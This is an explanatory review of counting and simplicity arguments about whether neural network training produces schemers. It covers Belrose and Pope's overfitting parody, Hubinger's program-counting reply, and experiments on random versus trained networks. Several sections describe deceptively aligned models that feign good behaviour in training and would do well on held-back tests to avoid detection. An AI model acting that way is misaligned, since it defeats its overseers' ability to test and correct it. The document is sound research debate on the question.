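The 992 training answers contain about 14,000 bits of information, or less than two kilobytes, while a full answer sheet takes 179 megabytes. If a network gets most of the other answers right, nearly all of that success must come from its inductive bias rather than the training data.

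If each training step only halved the possibilities, as in Carlsmith's example, training would need more than 600 million steps to overcome odds like these. The addition runs took under two hours each, which would require over 80,000 steps a second. So either a single step can do far more than halve the possibilities, or training never gave all the functions equal weight.

### Networks trained to fail on new data

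Someone could object that a real network may be unable to compute the bad functions behind most of these answer sheets, in which case those functions shouldn't count and the parody's premises are false. But Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to fail on new examples, which shows that real networks can compute at least some of these functions. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2019), which Goldstein co-wrote, describes how they "poisoned" the loss to do this.

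Suppose *q* is the probability that the network gives to the correct label of an example. The ordinary loss is the average of −log *q*, which is zero when the network is certain of every correct label. Huang and colleagues took a further set of examples from the same source and rewarded the network for getting those wrong:

poisoned loss = (1 − β) × average of −log *q* on the training set + β × average of −log(1 − *q*) on the poison set.

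β sets how much weight the poison examples get in the loss. A large enough network can bring both parts of the loss close to zero by getting all the training examples right and all the poison examples wrong. What it learns from the poison set carries over to test examples in neither set, so it does badly on those too.

In one experiment, networks learned to separate two classes of points arranged in a spiral, known as a swiss roll. Ordinary SGD fit the training points perfectly and classified 98.5% of the test points correctly. Networks trained with the poisoned loss also fit the training points almost perfectly, but they scored below 53% on the test (guessing would get 50%). To locate such networks, the experimenters took a copy of the ordinary network after every tenth pass through the data and continued training it with the poisoned loss. They found a bad network close by each time, so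 the ordinary run had passed near bad networks throughout training and still ended at a good one.

They repeated the comparison with photographs of house numbers, using ResNet-18, a standard image network. The ordinary network got 97.1% of the test images right and the poisoned one 28.2%. Both got 100% on the training images, and they had the same design, starting parameters and settings apart from β. Belrose and Pope write that poisoned networks do no better than chance. That is about right for the spiral, but picking one of ten digits at random would get about 10% of the house numbers right, so the poisoned network did better than chance there, though still very badly.

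Others have found the same thing. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) extends the experiment to the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image datasets by adding mislabeled examples to the training data, and again produces networks that fit the original data but generalize poorly. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) tries to explain why training from a random starting point almost always finds a solution that generalizes well, even though many solutions generalize badly.

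These experiments answer the objection that bad networks don't exist, but they don't show that most networks are bad. The answer sheets show that most functions are bad, but many different parameter settings can compute the same function, so it doesn't follow that most networks are bad.

### What the trained networks did

The parody also needs a false conclusion. For the addition example, Belrose and Pope say only that the networks do generalize to the test set. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) ran the experiment for *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*. They wanted a formula for how a network's performance changes with more data, more parameters or longer training, and weren't studying overfitting. Addition was a hard case because its curve bends so sharply. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in chatbots, on between 144 and 1,008 sums. At about 415 sums, the curve becomes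 much steeper, so each further example helps more than before.

For the runs with 992 sums, Belrose and Pope plotted the network's average loss on new problems over the course of training. This loss falls as the network gives more probability to the right answers, but it isn't the percentage of answers that are right, which is what the calculation above was about. An accuracy figure would have made their example tighter.

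Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with 269,722 parameters on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures of ten kinds of things. The network had more than five times as many parameters as training examples. It fit the training pictures perfectly and got 92% of the test pictures right. A function that fits the training data but is otherwise random would have a chance of less than 10^(−1,989) of getting even half of the 10,000 test pictures right, by the same formula with *p* = 1/10.

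Belrose and Pope add that if counting worked, larger networks should generalize worse, because they can compute more functions, most of which do badly on new data. They say that wider networks usually generalize better and never worse. A footnote limits this claim to networks trained with a particular recipe, which adjusts the starting parameters and the step size to the width. Without that limit, "never" would be wrong. Caballero and colleagues, for example, fit their formula to translation models that show double descent, in which performance on new data gets worse for a while as the network grows and then improves again. The long-run trend is still the opposite of what we would expect if counting worked.

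Their last piece of evidence is weaker than they make it sound. They write that John Miller and colleagues found training performance to be an excellent predictor of test performance, even when the test looks quite different from the training data. One commenter suggested, correctly, that the study made a different comparison. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared accuracy on new examples of the same kind as the training data with accuracy on new examples of a different kind, such as pictures from another source. The two were strongly correlated across many models and tasks.

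The correlation doesn't tell us whether networks overfit, because it compares accuracy on two kinds of new data and leaves out training accuracy. A network that gets 100% on its training pictures, 40% on new pictures of the same kind and 30% on pictures from elsewhere overfits badly, but it could fit the correlation perfectly. Another participant replied to the commenter that using training performance would probably make little difference, and that for alignment the comparison that matters is between the two kinds of new data. That may be so, but it is a different claim from the one in the post. The correlation also has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found it weaker for some kinds of artificial image corruption and for a task with tissue samples. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that with noisy data and irrelevant features, models that do better on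 familiar data can do worse on unfamiliar data.

### Is the conclusion known to be false?

Belrose and Pope call it obviously false that networks should always memorize their training data and fail to generalize. With the word "always", the claim is obviously false, but networks do sometimes overfit, even when no one has poisoned their training data.

Huang and colleagues built a task in which a network had to separate rings of red and blue points. The network succeeded when the gap between the inner rings was wide, but when they narrowed the gap, ordinary SGD picked out individual red points instead of finding the circle. *Grokking* (2022) reports that a network trained on small tables of mathematical operations can fit its training examples long before it does well on new ones. Stopping the training early would leave an overfitted network. Carlsmith himself mentions a similar pattern in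 a footnote, where a network reaches zero training error while its test error is still high, and the test error falls only with further training.

The most useful case may be a linear model that Huang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for comparison with their ResNet. It computes a weighted sum of pixel values and products of pairs of pixels. It had 298,369 parameters, about as many as the ResNet, and SGD trained it to 100% accuracy on the same images, but it scored only 49% on the test set, while the ResNet scored 92%. The linear model overfit, as the counting argument implies it should, and the ResNet did not, although in both cases the functions that fit the training images but generalize badly vastly outnumbered those that generalize well.

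But 49% is also far better than the 10% we would expect from a random function. Counting implies that a trained network will do no better than guessing on new data, which is much worse than what people ordinarily call overfitting. That is false of the network, and even of the linear model that overfit. The strict parody therefore doesn't depend on overfitting being rare. A single ordinary network that scores 92% is enough to show that training doesn't pick evenly among the functions that fit the data.

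A defender could also reply that the parody's conclusion was never false, because it says "other things equal" and SGD turned out to have an inductive bias toward networks that generalize. This does save the conclusion, but Carlsmith's strict argument has the same words in its conclusion. If an unknown bias can outweigh odds of 10^185,000,000 to one, then we can infer very little from the number of schemer-like goals until we know which way the bias goes.

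The hazy parody is harder to judge because it concludes only that, without a reason to think otherwise, the possibility that networks overfit deserves substantial weight. A forecaster who gives rain a 25% chance isn't wrong just because the day stays dry. And engineers do take overfitting seriously when they train a new kind of network on a small dataset, which is why they hold back some data to test for it. Belrose and Pope answer that there is now a mountain of evidence against the hazy conclusion, and that deep learning wouldn't be economically useful unless it were strongly biased toward generalizing the way humans want. Nobody who has that evidence should still expect massive overfitting from standard methods. But the evidence came from observing trained networks, and the hazy conclusion was only meant to hold in the absence of such evidence. The systems that make money are also a favorably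 biased sample, because people kept them after discarding others.

### Did people solve overfitting by working on it?

Another commenter took this further, arguing that overfitting looks rare today because people put a lot of thought into techniques that prevent it. Someone who didn't yet have those techniques would have met the problem several times before solving it, and would have been right to expect it. The commenter thought we are in that position with scheming, so a problem people have already solved is the wrong comparison. The commenter admitted to not knowing the history of neural networks well. In a further reply, someone made a similar point and complained that Belrose and Pope leave out years of research on regularization, the general name for techniques that discourage overfitting.

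The experiments already described provide some support for this. Caballero and colleagues trained their addition networks with weight decay, a common form of regularization that pulls the parameters toward zero. *Grokking* reports that weight decay can bring a striking improvement on small mathematical tasks. So Belrose and Pope's own example doesn't show what a network does when nobody has tried to prevent overfitting.

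Other results suggest that regularization can't be the whole explanation. Huang and colleagues trained another standard image network with 13 different procedures, two of which didn't use the slope of the loss. All 13 networks generalized far better than the linear model. The researchers also gave their ordinary and poisoned house-number networks identical settings, so any regularization in those settings wasn't enough to prevent overfitting when the loss rewarded it. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* also rules out the choice of training procedure as the main cause and suggests that the special structure of neural networks may be responsible. But people designed that structure too, and they kept the designs that worked. So the tendency to generalize may well depend on decades of choosing among networks, though not on any single trick.

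If the objection is right, the hazy argument is easier to defend, because it was reasonable to expect overfitting until people learned how to avoid it. The objection also offers some hope that people might learn to avoid scheming. The commenter who raised regularization made the same point, and thought a similar number of years of effort could probably achieve this. Carlsmith suggests some places to start, such as training on shorter tasks, or looking for bad goals and training against them before the model understands its situation.

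But the people who worked on overfitting could always measure it by testing the network on data they had held back, so they saw at once whether a technique had helped. The same test might not reveal scheming, because a schemer would try to do well on the held-back data too.

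## Whether the two arguments count the same things

Belrose and Pope's calculation counts functions instead of parameter settings. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks this is the parody's mistake. In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (27 February 2024), he agreed that counting functions wrongly predicts overfitting. But he argued that a sound counting argument is about algorithms or parameter settings, and that counting those gives the correct prediction that networks generalize. If he is right, the parody refutes only a version of the argument that he says he never held.

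### One function, many programs

A function is like an answer sheet, while a program is a set of instructions for working out the answers. Different programs can compute the same function. For example, a program can double a number by multiplying it by two, adding it to itself, or multiplying it by four and halving the result.

Parameter settings work the same way. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by two parameters, each a whole number from 1 to 6. It would have 36 possible settings but only 18 possible functions, because different pairs can have the same product. Four settings multiply the input by 12 (2 × 6, 3 × 4, 4 × 3 and 6 × 2), but only one multiplies it by 25. These two functions are equally likely if we count functions, but multiplying by 12 is four times as likely if we count settings.

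In a real network, swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the function. There are 3,628,800 ways to order a layer of ten neurons. This is true of good and bad networks alike, so it doesn't favor either. A function that needs only part of the network can be produced by more parameter settings, because the parameters in the unused part can take almost any value.

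### Hubinger's exercise about a line

Hubinger asked readers to find the mistake in an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Take some points that lie on a straight line, and use a universal prior to compare learning the line with memorizing the points.
2. There is only one way to implement the line.
3. There are many ways to memorize the points, because the outputs everywhere else can be anything.
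4. Since there are more ways to memorize, memorizing has the greater total measure.
5. So the learner will memorize the points.

He thinks Belrose and Pope would have to blame step 4, which he accepts. In his view the mistake is in step 2. Many different programs draw the same line, because we can add comments or other junk that has no effect to the shortest one. A proper count includes all of these programs.

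The universal prior is a way of giving probabilities to programs before seeing any data. Imagine a computer that can run any program and reads it one bit at a time from a tape, where a coin toss decides each bit. The chance that the tape begins with one particular 20-bit program is 2^(−20), or about one in a million. For a 60-bit program, it is about one in a billion billion. To get the weight of a function, add up the chances of all the programs that compute it:

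weight of a function = sum of 2^(−length) over all programs that compute it.

(No complete program may be the beginning of another, or the sum would count some tapes twice. Some random tapes also make the computer run forever, so theorists leave those out and scale up the rest.)

A finite version shows why this predicts generalization. Suppose every program is 100 bits long and the computer ignores any bits it doesn't need. A rule for the line takes 20 bits. The other 80 can be anything, so 2^80 programs contain the rule. A lookup table that stores the points takes 60 bits, which leaves 40 free, so 2^40 programs contain the table. That is 2^40, or about a trillion, times fewer than contain the rule.

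Step 3 is true, but it doesn't increase the total number of programs that contain the table, because each bit that doubles the number of overfitted functions also halves the number of programs for each one. Suppose the first 10 bits after the table choose among 1,024 ways of behaving on all other inputs. Each of these overfitted functions has 30 free bits and therefore 2^30 programs, so the total is still 1,024 × 2^30 = 2^40.

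The same is true of the addition problems. The 992 training answers contain about 14,000 bits, so a program that looks them up needs at least that many. A program that adds might take 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of code, which is plenty in most programming languages. Adding then gets about 2^13,000 times as much weight as looking up the answers, even though the bad answer sheets far outnumber the good ones.

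This way of counting also doesn't imply that larger networks generalize worse. If the programs are 200 bits long instead of 100, 2^180 of them implement the rule and 2^140 implement the table, which is the same ratio as with 100 bits. One commenter argued that larger networks should favor simple functions even more, because they have room for simple algorithms that need a lot of computation.

The lengths depend on the programming language. Carlsmith points out that people often ignore this, because any universal computer can imitate any other if its program starts with the right instructions, and those instructions add only a constant number of bits. He isn't sure when the constant matters. It could certainly matter for the line, since the table would be shorter than the rule in a language where the rule took 70 bits. For addition, the table would be shorter only in a language strange enough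 to close a gap of 13,000 bits.

Belrose objected that the universal prior isn't indifferent between possibilities, because it gives exponentially more weight to shorter programs. Hubinger answered that the prior assumes only that each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the preference for short programs follows from this. Both descriptions are accurate, since a prior that treats bits evenly gives very different weights to different functions. Belrose acknowledged that the disagreement might be about terminology.

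### The same method applied to schemers

Hubinger's way of counting gives the right answer about overfitting, but we can't tell what it implies about scheming without knowing how many bits each kind of model takes. Nobody knows that, so all the bit counts in this table are invented. The programs are again 100 bits long.

| | Non-schemer | Schemer, if scheming takes little extra reasoning | Schemer, if it takes more |
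|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and planning | 40 bits | 40 bits | 40 bits |
| Goal | 20 bits | 5 bits | 5 bits |
| Reasoning about when to behave | 0 bits | 10 bits | 20 bits |
| Free bits left | 40 | 45 | 35 |
| Number of programs | 2^40 | 2^45 | 2^35 |

The schemer's goal takes few bits to specify because almost any long-term goal will do. The program only has to treat the next few bits as a goal, whatever they are. But a schemer also needs bits for the reasoning about when to behave. Schemers outnumber non-schemers by 32 to 1 if this reasoning takes 10 bits, but are outnumbered by the same ratio if it takes 20.

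Hubinger's analysis, as Carlsmith describes it, adds up the complexity of a model's picture of the world, its planning procedure and its goal, and treats only the goal as differing between models. The analysis leaves out the third row of the table, which decides the result here. So the evidence that networks generalize neither refutes this kind of counting argument nor supports the conclusion about schemers.

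### Christs, Luthers and Pascals

Belrose replied that she had never seen any actual math behind the counting argument for scheming, only informal remarks about the number of "Christs", "Martin Luthers" and "Blaise Pascals". These names come from a 2022 talk by Hubinger on how likely deceptive alignment (his term for scheming) is. A Christ is a model with built-in goals that are exactly what its makers wanted. A Luther has a goal that refers to some description of what they wanted, as Martin Luther relied on the Bible. A Pascal can care about anything, and behaves well because it expects punishment otherwise. Hubinger said that there is essentially one Christ, more Luthers (because they can point to different but equivalent Bibles), and a huge number of Pascals.

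Belrose took this to be a count of functions, and it partly looks like one. Pascals with different goals would eventually behave differently, so they compute different functions. But two Luthers who point to identical Bibles behave identically, so there Hubinger was counting implementations. If we are counting programs or parameter settings, it is as wrong to say that there is only one Christ as to say that there is only one way to implement a line, because adding a comment to the program gives us another.

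Hubinger answered that he was explaining the argument at a very high level in a talk, and that he has never believed in counting functions. He was less definite at the talk itself, when someone asked whether "model space" meant a model's behavior or its parameters. He said the two don't quite match one to one, since a network can implement the same function in several ways, but that the match is "pretty close" and he usually meant one or the other.

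Whether a better version of the argument exists matters more than what Hubinger had in mind in 2022. Belrose pointed out that when counting functions, it is at least clear why someone might think there are more schemers. The claim that more *parameter settings* correspond to schemers is substantive and empirical, and could easily be false. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had read a draft of the post, wrote in March 2024 that he would consider the case closed until someone set out the supposedly valid arguments.

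Belrose also argued that programs on a tape are a poor model of neural networks. Deep learning adjusts the parameters of a formula whose structure and size are fixed in advance, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. Turner thought an argument about random programs would be even weaker than one about functions, which at least has something to do with networks.

Hubinger replied that it is trivial to restrict the method to algorithms of a fixed size. The 100-bit example shows that this is possible, since all its programs have the same length. But the example also assumes that the computer ignores leftover bits, and it doesn't show whether trained networks have anything comparable. Hubinger said he was using the universal prior only to expose a mistake in the post's reasoning, and that the prior gets some things about networks badly wrong. He compared it to a proof checker,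 which can catch a bad step but can't show that the assumptions are true.

The choice of model of computation can change the answer. Hubinger once thought that a prior over circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations, might rule out deceptive models, but he later changed his mind. Belrose thinks Hubinger's original view was probably right.

### Did anyone ever count functions?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, called the comparison with overfitting a strawman. He said that nearly all earlier arguments of this kind mention "bits" or "complexity", and that this shows they are not about counting functions. He thought Carlsmith's report might be an exception, but that it used a vaguer idea of counting that could fit many different inductive biases. Belrose replied that arguments about bits and complexity are about simplicity, not counting. She thought she had attacked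 the strongest version, because counting programs or parameters supports the conclusion even less.

Greenblatt didn't think the existing arguments were solid. He called Hubinger's talk sloppy, but thought there was a reasonable intuition behind it. To do well in training, a capable model has to predict many things about the distant future, but it only needs to compute its expected reward once. So if we picked one of the model's internal predictions at random and made it the model's goal, we would be much more likely to get a goal about the distant future than one about reward. This assumes that the model stores its goal in a distinct place, which Greenblatt thought it reasonable to dispute.

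Hubinger also claimed that the post's way of counting "does not yield any well-defined mathematical object at all", which is too strong. The addition example has finitely many questions and answers, so the set of functions is well defined. The claim is more plausible for real-valued inputs and outputs, where there are infinitely many functions and no obvious way to weight them evenly.

Turner and Hubinger agreed on more than the tone of their thread suggests. Both think counting functions is a mistake. Both would accept an argument about the actual parameter space of neural networks, but neither thought people understood that space well enough to make one. Turner said a repaired argument would have to estimate the volume of parameter space that leads to scheming, taking into account how many ways a network can implement each function. He thought anyone who could do this could probably make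 fundamental contributions to the theory of why deep learning generalizes.

Turner preferred the draft, where the stated mistake was counting functions instead of parameter settings. In the published post, the mistake is indifference reasoning in general. Belrose defended that change. She said the correct method weights parameter settings by how likely a network is to start with them before training. She wouldn't call that counting, because it doesn't treat possibilities as equal merely for lack of information.

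Belrose suggested using the neural network Gaussian process, a mathematical model of very wide networks that researchers had already studied. Hubinger said this was exactly the sort of counting argument he likes, but that it is hard to get from such low-level properties to something like deception. She told him to go ahead and make the argument.

### The simplicity argument and its own parody

People often present the strict counting argument together with an argument about simplicity. Since almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, SGD could find a schemer whose goal is very simple. A non-schemer needs one of a few specific goals, which may be more complex. So if SGD favors simple models, it favors schemers.

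Carlsmith complains that this discussion is often vague about what simplicity means. Hubinger measures it by how long the code would be if someone rewrote the network's algorithm in a language like Python. Carlsmith prefers to ask how many of the network's parameters the algorithm uses, since SGD has a limited supply of them. In a third, trivial sense, "simpler" just means "more probable". If a town has a thousand equally likely suspects, "the murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". SGD then tends to find simpler models by definition, and calling schemers simple gives no further reason to expect them. Belrose and Pope make a similar objection.

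Carlsmith thinks schemers can probably have simpler goals, but that the difference may be tiny. He imagines a model with a trillion parameters that uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. That is about a million parameters per concept, or a millionth of the model. A schemer saves less than that, because it still has to understand honesty if its training rewards honesty. It might save only some of the parameters needed to turn a concept it already has into a goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts, it can label each one with 50 bits, so at one parameter per bit the saving is at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

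Whether 50 parameters is a small number depends on how SGD favors simplicity. Carlsmith finds it most plausible that simple algorithms leave more parameters free for other useful work, in which case 50 out of a trillion would hardly matter. But if each extra bit halves a model's probability, as under the universal prior, then 50 bits change the odds by a factor of about a million billion. Carlsmith understands Hubinger to be assuming something like this, but doesn't take it for granted.

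He also notices that a strong preference for simple goals has an odd implication. If "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, training a model to collect gold coins might produce a schemer with that goal, even though hydrogen never came up in training. He doubts this, partly because he doubts that we can ignore the path training takes.

Belrose and Pope also wrote a parody of the simplicity argument. Outside its training data, an overfitted network can compute something very simple, such as giving the same answer to every question. A network that generalizes must do something complicated on new inputs. The parody's conclusion is that SGD will prefer overfitting because it is simpler. They think the parody is about as plausible as the simplicity argument for schemers, and they reject both because the parody's conclusion is false.

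Carlsmith replied the next day that fitting the training data and then switching to a completely different function doesn't seem simple at all. He also found it strange that a preference for simplicity would predict overfitting, if simplicity is what functions that don't overfit have in common.

He is right about the addition network. A program that answers 7 to every new question still has to store the 992 training answers and recognize the questions they belong to, which takes far more code than adding. The parody compares only what the two networks do on new inputs. Once we include the code for the training questions, its premise that overfitting is simpler is false. It therefore fails in the same way as the argument about cats and penguins.

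The parody does reveal a gap in the original argument, though. It leaves out the resources needed to memorize the answers, and the argument for schemers can leave out the resources needed for the extra reasoning that scheming requires. Carlsmith thinks this extra reasoning matters more than the simplicity of schemers' goals. But we can put a lower limit on the resources needed to memorize 992 answers, whereas nobody has measured those needed for scheming.

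### Byrnes on models that can already scheme

In a later comment on the post, the researcher Steven Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin", and that neither predicts overfitting. He was replying to a reviewer who had praised the comparison with overfitting as important and underappreciated. The comment mentions GPT-5, so it dates from August 2025 at the earliest.

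In his example, the counting argument is that a list beginning "the goal is aardvark, the goal is abacus" is much longer than a list containing only "the goal is helpfulness". The simplicity argument is that "the goal is" is a shorter text than "the goal is helpfulness", and if a program stops there, the random bits that follow will supply the goal. If those bits can specify 1,024 goals, we can either count 1,024 programs for every one that specifies helpfulness, or say that leaving the goal open saves 10 bits. These are the same advantage, because 2^10 is 1,024.

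The reviewer objected that deception is more complicated than honesty because it takes long-term planning. Byrnes agreed that, other things equal, counting is evidence against a network being able to plan and deceive. Networks with random parameters can't do it, and neither could GPT-2, a language model from 2019. But the argument about schemers concerns powerful AI systems, which are assumed to have these abilities, so it doesn't matter how unlikely a random network is to have them.

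In the invented table, this means moving the bits for reasoning about when to behave into the row that every model shares. Those bits then cancel out, so schemers lead by 15 bits, or 32,768 to 1, whether that reasoning takes 10 bits or 20.

Scheming and overfitting seem to differ in a relevant way. A network that adds correctly doesn't already contain a table of memorized answers, so an overfitted network has to use extra capacity to store one. A capable model, however, may already contain most of what it needs to scheme.

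It is less clear how much of the penalty against scheming cancels out. A model might be able to plan a deception but still need something extra to use that ability throughout training. Byrnes says that deception takes more computation, because the model has to keep track of both the truth and its story, and he counts this as evidence against scheming, though possibly negligible evidence. He also grants that counting gives negligible evidence for AI doom if there are other reasons to think that models won't scheme in this way, and he isn't sure that counting is a good way to think about today's language models. After reading his comment, the reviewer lowered the post's score from 9 to 1.

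### Whether the repaired argument still proves too much

In an exchange with a different commenter, the reviewer also questioned what counting possibilities adds when some are much more probable than others. Suppose a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible value for its chance of heads is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is close to 0.6.

The commenter replied that a count always needs weights. They said that for every reasonable way they knew to model what networks tend to learn, the unwanted generalizations that fit the training data still "vastly outweigh" the wanted ones.

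The reviewer asked why this wouldn't rule out everything that deep learning already does well. Image recognition and speech synthesis work only because networks often generalize as their developers want. Chatbots taught to follow instructions with English examples can also follow instructions in other languages. The reviewer also cited a game-playing network that learned the wrong goal until its developers varied a small part of its training.

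This objection works against arguments that mention only the number of possibilities. The website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that an AI might pursue something other than what its developers trained it to pursue "because there are many ways to perform well in training". There are also many ways for an image classifier to perform well in training. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives as an example the argument that goals compatible with human survival take up only a tiny corner of a vast space of goals. To apply this to a neural network, we would need to know whether the parameters that produce those goals also take up only a tiny part of the parameter space.

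The commenter's claim already includes weights, so the successes of deep learning don't directly refute it. But the commenter has to explain why the weights favor the wanted result for pictures and the unwanted one for goals. One explanation, from Byrnes, is that a capable model with almost any long-term goal might give the right answers in training. If so, more training examples could correct a picture classifier but not the model's goal.

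The simplest function that fits the training data might also not be the one the developers wanted. The reviewer accepts this, but thinks people who worry about misalignment should argue for it directly instead of pointing to the number of functions that fit. In a related discussion, a commenter defending the original argument replied that several simple functions could fit the same data, so a preference for simplicity doesn't guarantee the right one. That is true and consistent with what we know about overfitting, but to justify "vastly outweigh", the commenter would need the kind of estimate of parameter space that Hubinger and Turner both thought was out of reach in 2024.

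## Which networks are common and which ones training finds

For overfitting, researchers have made the kind of estimate that Hubinger and Turner wanted, at least in small networks. The volume hypothesis is that, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalize take up more of parameter space than those that don't. If so, a randomly picked setting that fits the training data should do well on new data, even though SGD didn't find it.

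### Drawing networks at random

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared the functions that SGD finds with those that random draws would find. The main network had two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each, or about 1.9 million parameters, and learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones using 10,000 images. The paper treated a function as a list of answers to 100 test images, which gives 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions. If all of them were equally likely, the chance of three or fewer mistakes would be about one in 10^25.

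Mingard and colleagues trained the network with SGD a million times from different starting points, and it made 1.88 mistakes on average. They couldn't draw random networks until one got all 10,000 training images right, so they estimated the result with a Gaussian process, the model of very wide networks that Belrose later suggested to Hubinger. The estimated random networks made 1.61 mistakes on average, slightly fewer than the SGD-trained ones. The two methods also found mostly the same functions. Only 913 functions turned up in both samples, but they accounted for 97.70% of SGD's results and 99.96% of the random ones. They concluded that the main inductive bias is present before training, in how parameters map to functions, and that SGD adds only smaller effects.

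The Gaussian process is exact only for infinitely wide networks, so this was indirect evidence about real ones. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues sampled real networks directly. Their "guess and check" method sets every parameter to a random number between −1 and 1, tests the network on the training images, and repeats until a network classifies them all correctly. This works only on tiny training sets, because random guessing labels 16 images from two classes correctly about once in 65,000 tries, and 32 images about once in four billion. They therefore used between 2 and 32 training images and LeNet, a small image network with over 10,000 parameters. LeNet could fit the training images while getting all 10,000 test images wrong, but the guessed networks did about as well on the test images as networks trained with SGD.

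Chiang and colleagues made that comparison only between guessed and trained networks with a similar training loss, after adjusting for the size of the weights. They write in their slides that without this restriction SGD "would perform much much better", because most guessed networks fit the training images with a higher loss.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a further problem, which is that the earlier study started SGD from unusually large weights, between −1 and 1. They collected 2,000 LeNets for each method, all of which classified 16 training images of zeros and sevens perfectly. With the earlier study's starting weights, the SGD networks averaged 83.6% on new images and the guessed ones 82.8%. Weights that large make the network's outputs so extreme that the loss is nearly zero as soon as every training image is classified correctly,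 which leaves SGD almost no slope to follow. With the standard smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The guessed networks did not improve, because scaling all the weights in a layer of this kind of network doesn't change which class it picks.

Random guessing mislabels half of the zeros and sevens. A random network that fits 16 examples mislabels about 17%, and one trained with SGD mislabels about 4%. On this task, the network's design greatly reduces error even without optimization, and SGD removes most of the error that remains. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from randomly guessed networks that already fit the training images, and it improved nearly all of them. They infer that the networks SGD tends to find take up only a small part of the space of networks that fit.

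This limits Hubinger's claim that counting parameter settings gives the correct prediction. Counting does predict that networks generalize, but not how well, and it misses the effect of size. When Peleg and Hein made their networks wider, the trained ones improved and the guessed ones stayed about the same. Adding layers made the guessed networks worse, while the trained ones got worse or stayed the same.

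The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, since one used 10,000 training images and the other 16. If SGD's advantage shrinks as the training set grows, both could be right. Guess and check can't settle this, because the number of guesses it needs grows exponentially with the number of images.

### Why a random network can generalize

In Hubinger's exercise, short programs get more weight because the computer ignores the bits they don't use. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for neural networks. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues suppose that a narrow "teacher" network answers every question correctly, then ask how likely a much wider "student" network with random weights is to compute the same function.

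A student network with 1,000 hidden neurons can copy a teacher with 10 hidden neurons, where both have 100 inputs and one output. The student has 100,000 weights going into its hidden neurons and 1,000 coming out. It copies the teacher by giving 10 of its hidden neurons the teacher's weights and setting the outgoing weights of the other 990 to zero. Those 990 neurons then don't affect the output, so their 99,000 incoming weights can take any value. This fixes only 2,000 of the student's 101,000 weights. If each weight has four possible values, a random student computes the teacher's function with probability *p* of at least 4^(−2,000).

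This number is tiny, but it is enough to guarantee generalization from a moderate amount of data. Guess and check would need about 1/*p* draws to hit a copy of the teacher, which always fits the training data. So the network it accepts is usually one of the first 1/*p* or so that it draws. Suppose one of these networks gets more than a fraction ε of new examples wrong. The chance that it still gets *N* training examples right is less than (1 − ε)^*N*, which is at most e^(−ε*N*). Adding this up over all the draws gives

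chance of accepting a bad network ≲ (1/*p*) × e^(−ε*N*).

The right-hand side becomes small once *N* is somewhat larger than −ln(*p*)/ε. In the example, the exact theorem requires about 28,000 training examples for a 95% chance that the random student gets at least 90% of new examples right. A standard bound that counts all 101,000 weights requires about 1.4 million examples.

The proof assumes that a narrow teacher exists, and nobody knows whether one does for real tasks. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate how small the teacher would have to be for ResNet-50, an image network with around 25 million parameters that gets about 25% of test images wrong on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The teacher would have to have only about 159,000 parameters and label the photographs perfectly, which no network of any size has done. They point out that the teacher only has to exist, and that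 ordinary training might be unable to find it.

For networks with more than two layers, their proof also needs weights that come from a fixed list of values. With continuous weights, the chance of copying a teacher exactly is zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, get around this by counting students whose weights are all close to a copy of the teacher and whose answers barely differ from it. They prove that a random deep network that fits *n* examples has an error rate of at most roughly

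*w* × *d* × *W* × *D* / *n*,

where *w* and *d* are the width and depth of the small network, *W* and *D* are those of the large one, and the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. They call this learner the "dumbest possible" because it pays no attention to simplicity. A version of the result holds even if someone has corrupted some of the training labels and the network has to fit those too.

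The guarantee weakens as the large network gets wider, which may be a real effect and not just the result of a loose proof. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorization, a simplified network that fills in a table of numbers by multiplying smaller tables together. It proves that with enough width, guess and check does no better than chance on new data, while gradient descent still generalizes. Adding layers to these networks improves guess and check, but it made the guessed LeNets worse. The result of counting parameter settings therefore depends on the network's design.

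### Measuring the space around a trained network

Guess and check is hopeless for large networks, but researchers can start from a trained network and estimate the size of the region around it where networks behave similarly. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, did this for Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters. They moved away from the trained parameters in random directions and measured how far they could go before the model's predictions changed noticeably. From these distances, they estimated that a random starting network would have about a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of already behaving like the trained one.

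The comparison between good and bad networks matters more than the absolute figure. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image networks with 3.4 million parameters each, one normally and one with a poisoned loss that rewarded mistakes on extra examples. The poisoned network ended up with less space around it, as the volume hypothesis predicts. For much of training, though, it had more space than the normal network, and it had less only after about 30,000 steps, when it started to overfit. They could also detect the difference using only ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. They hope methods like this will eventually help detect scheming.

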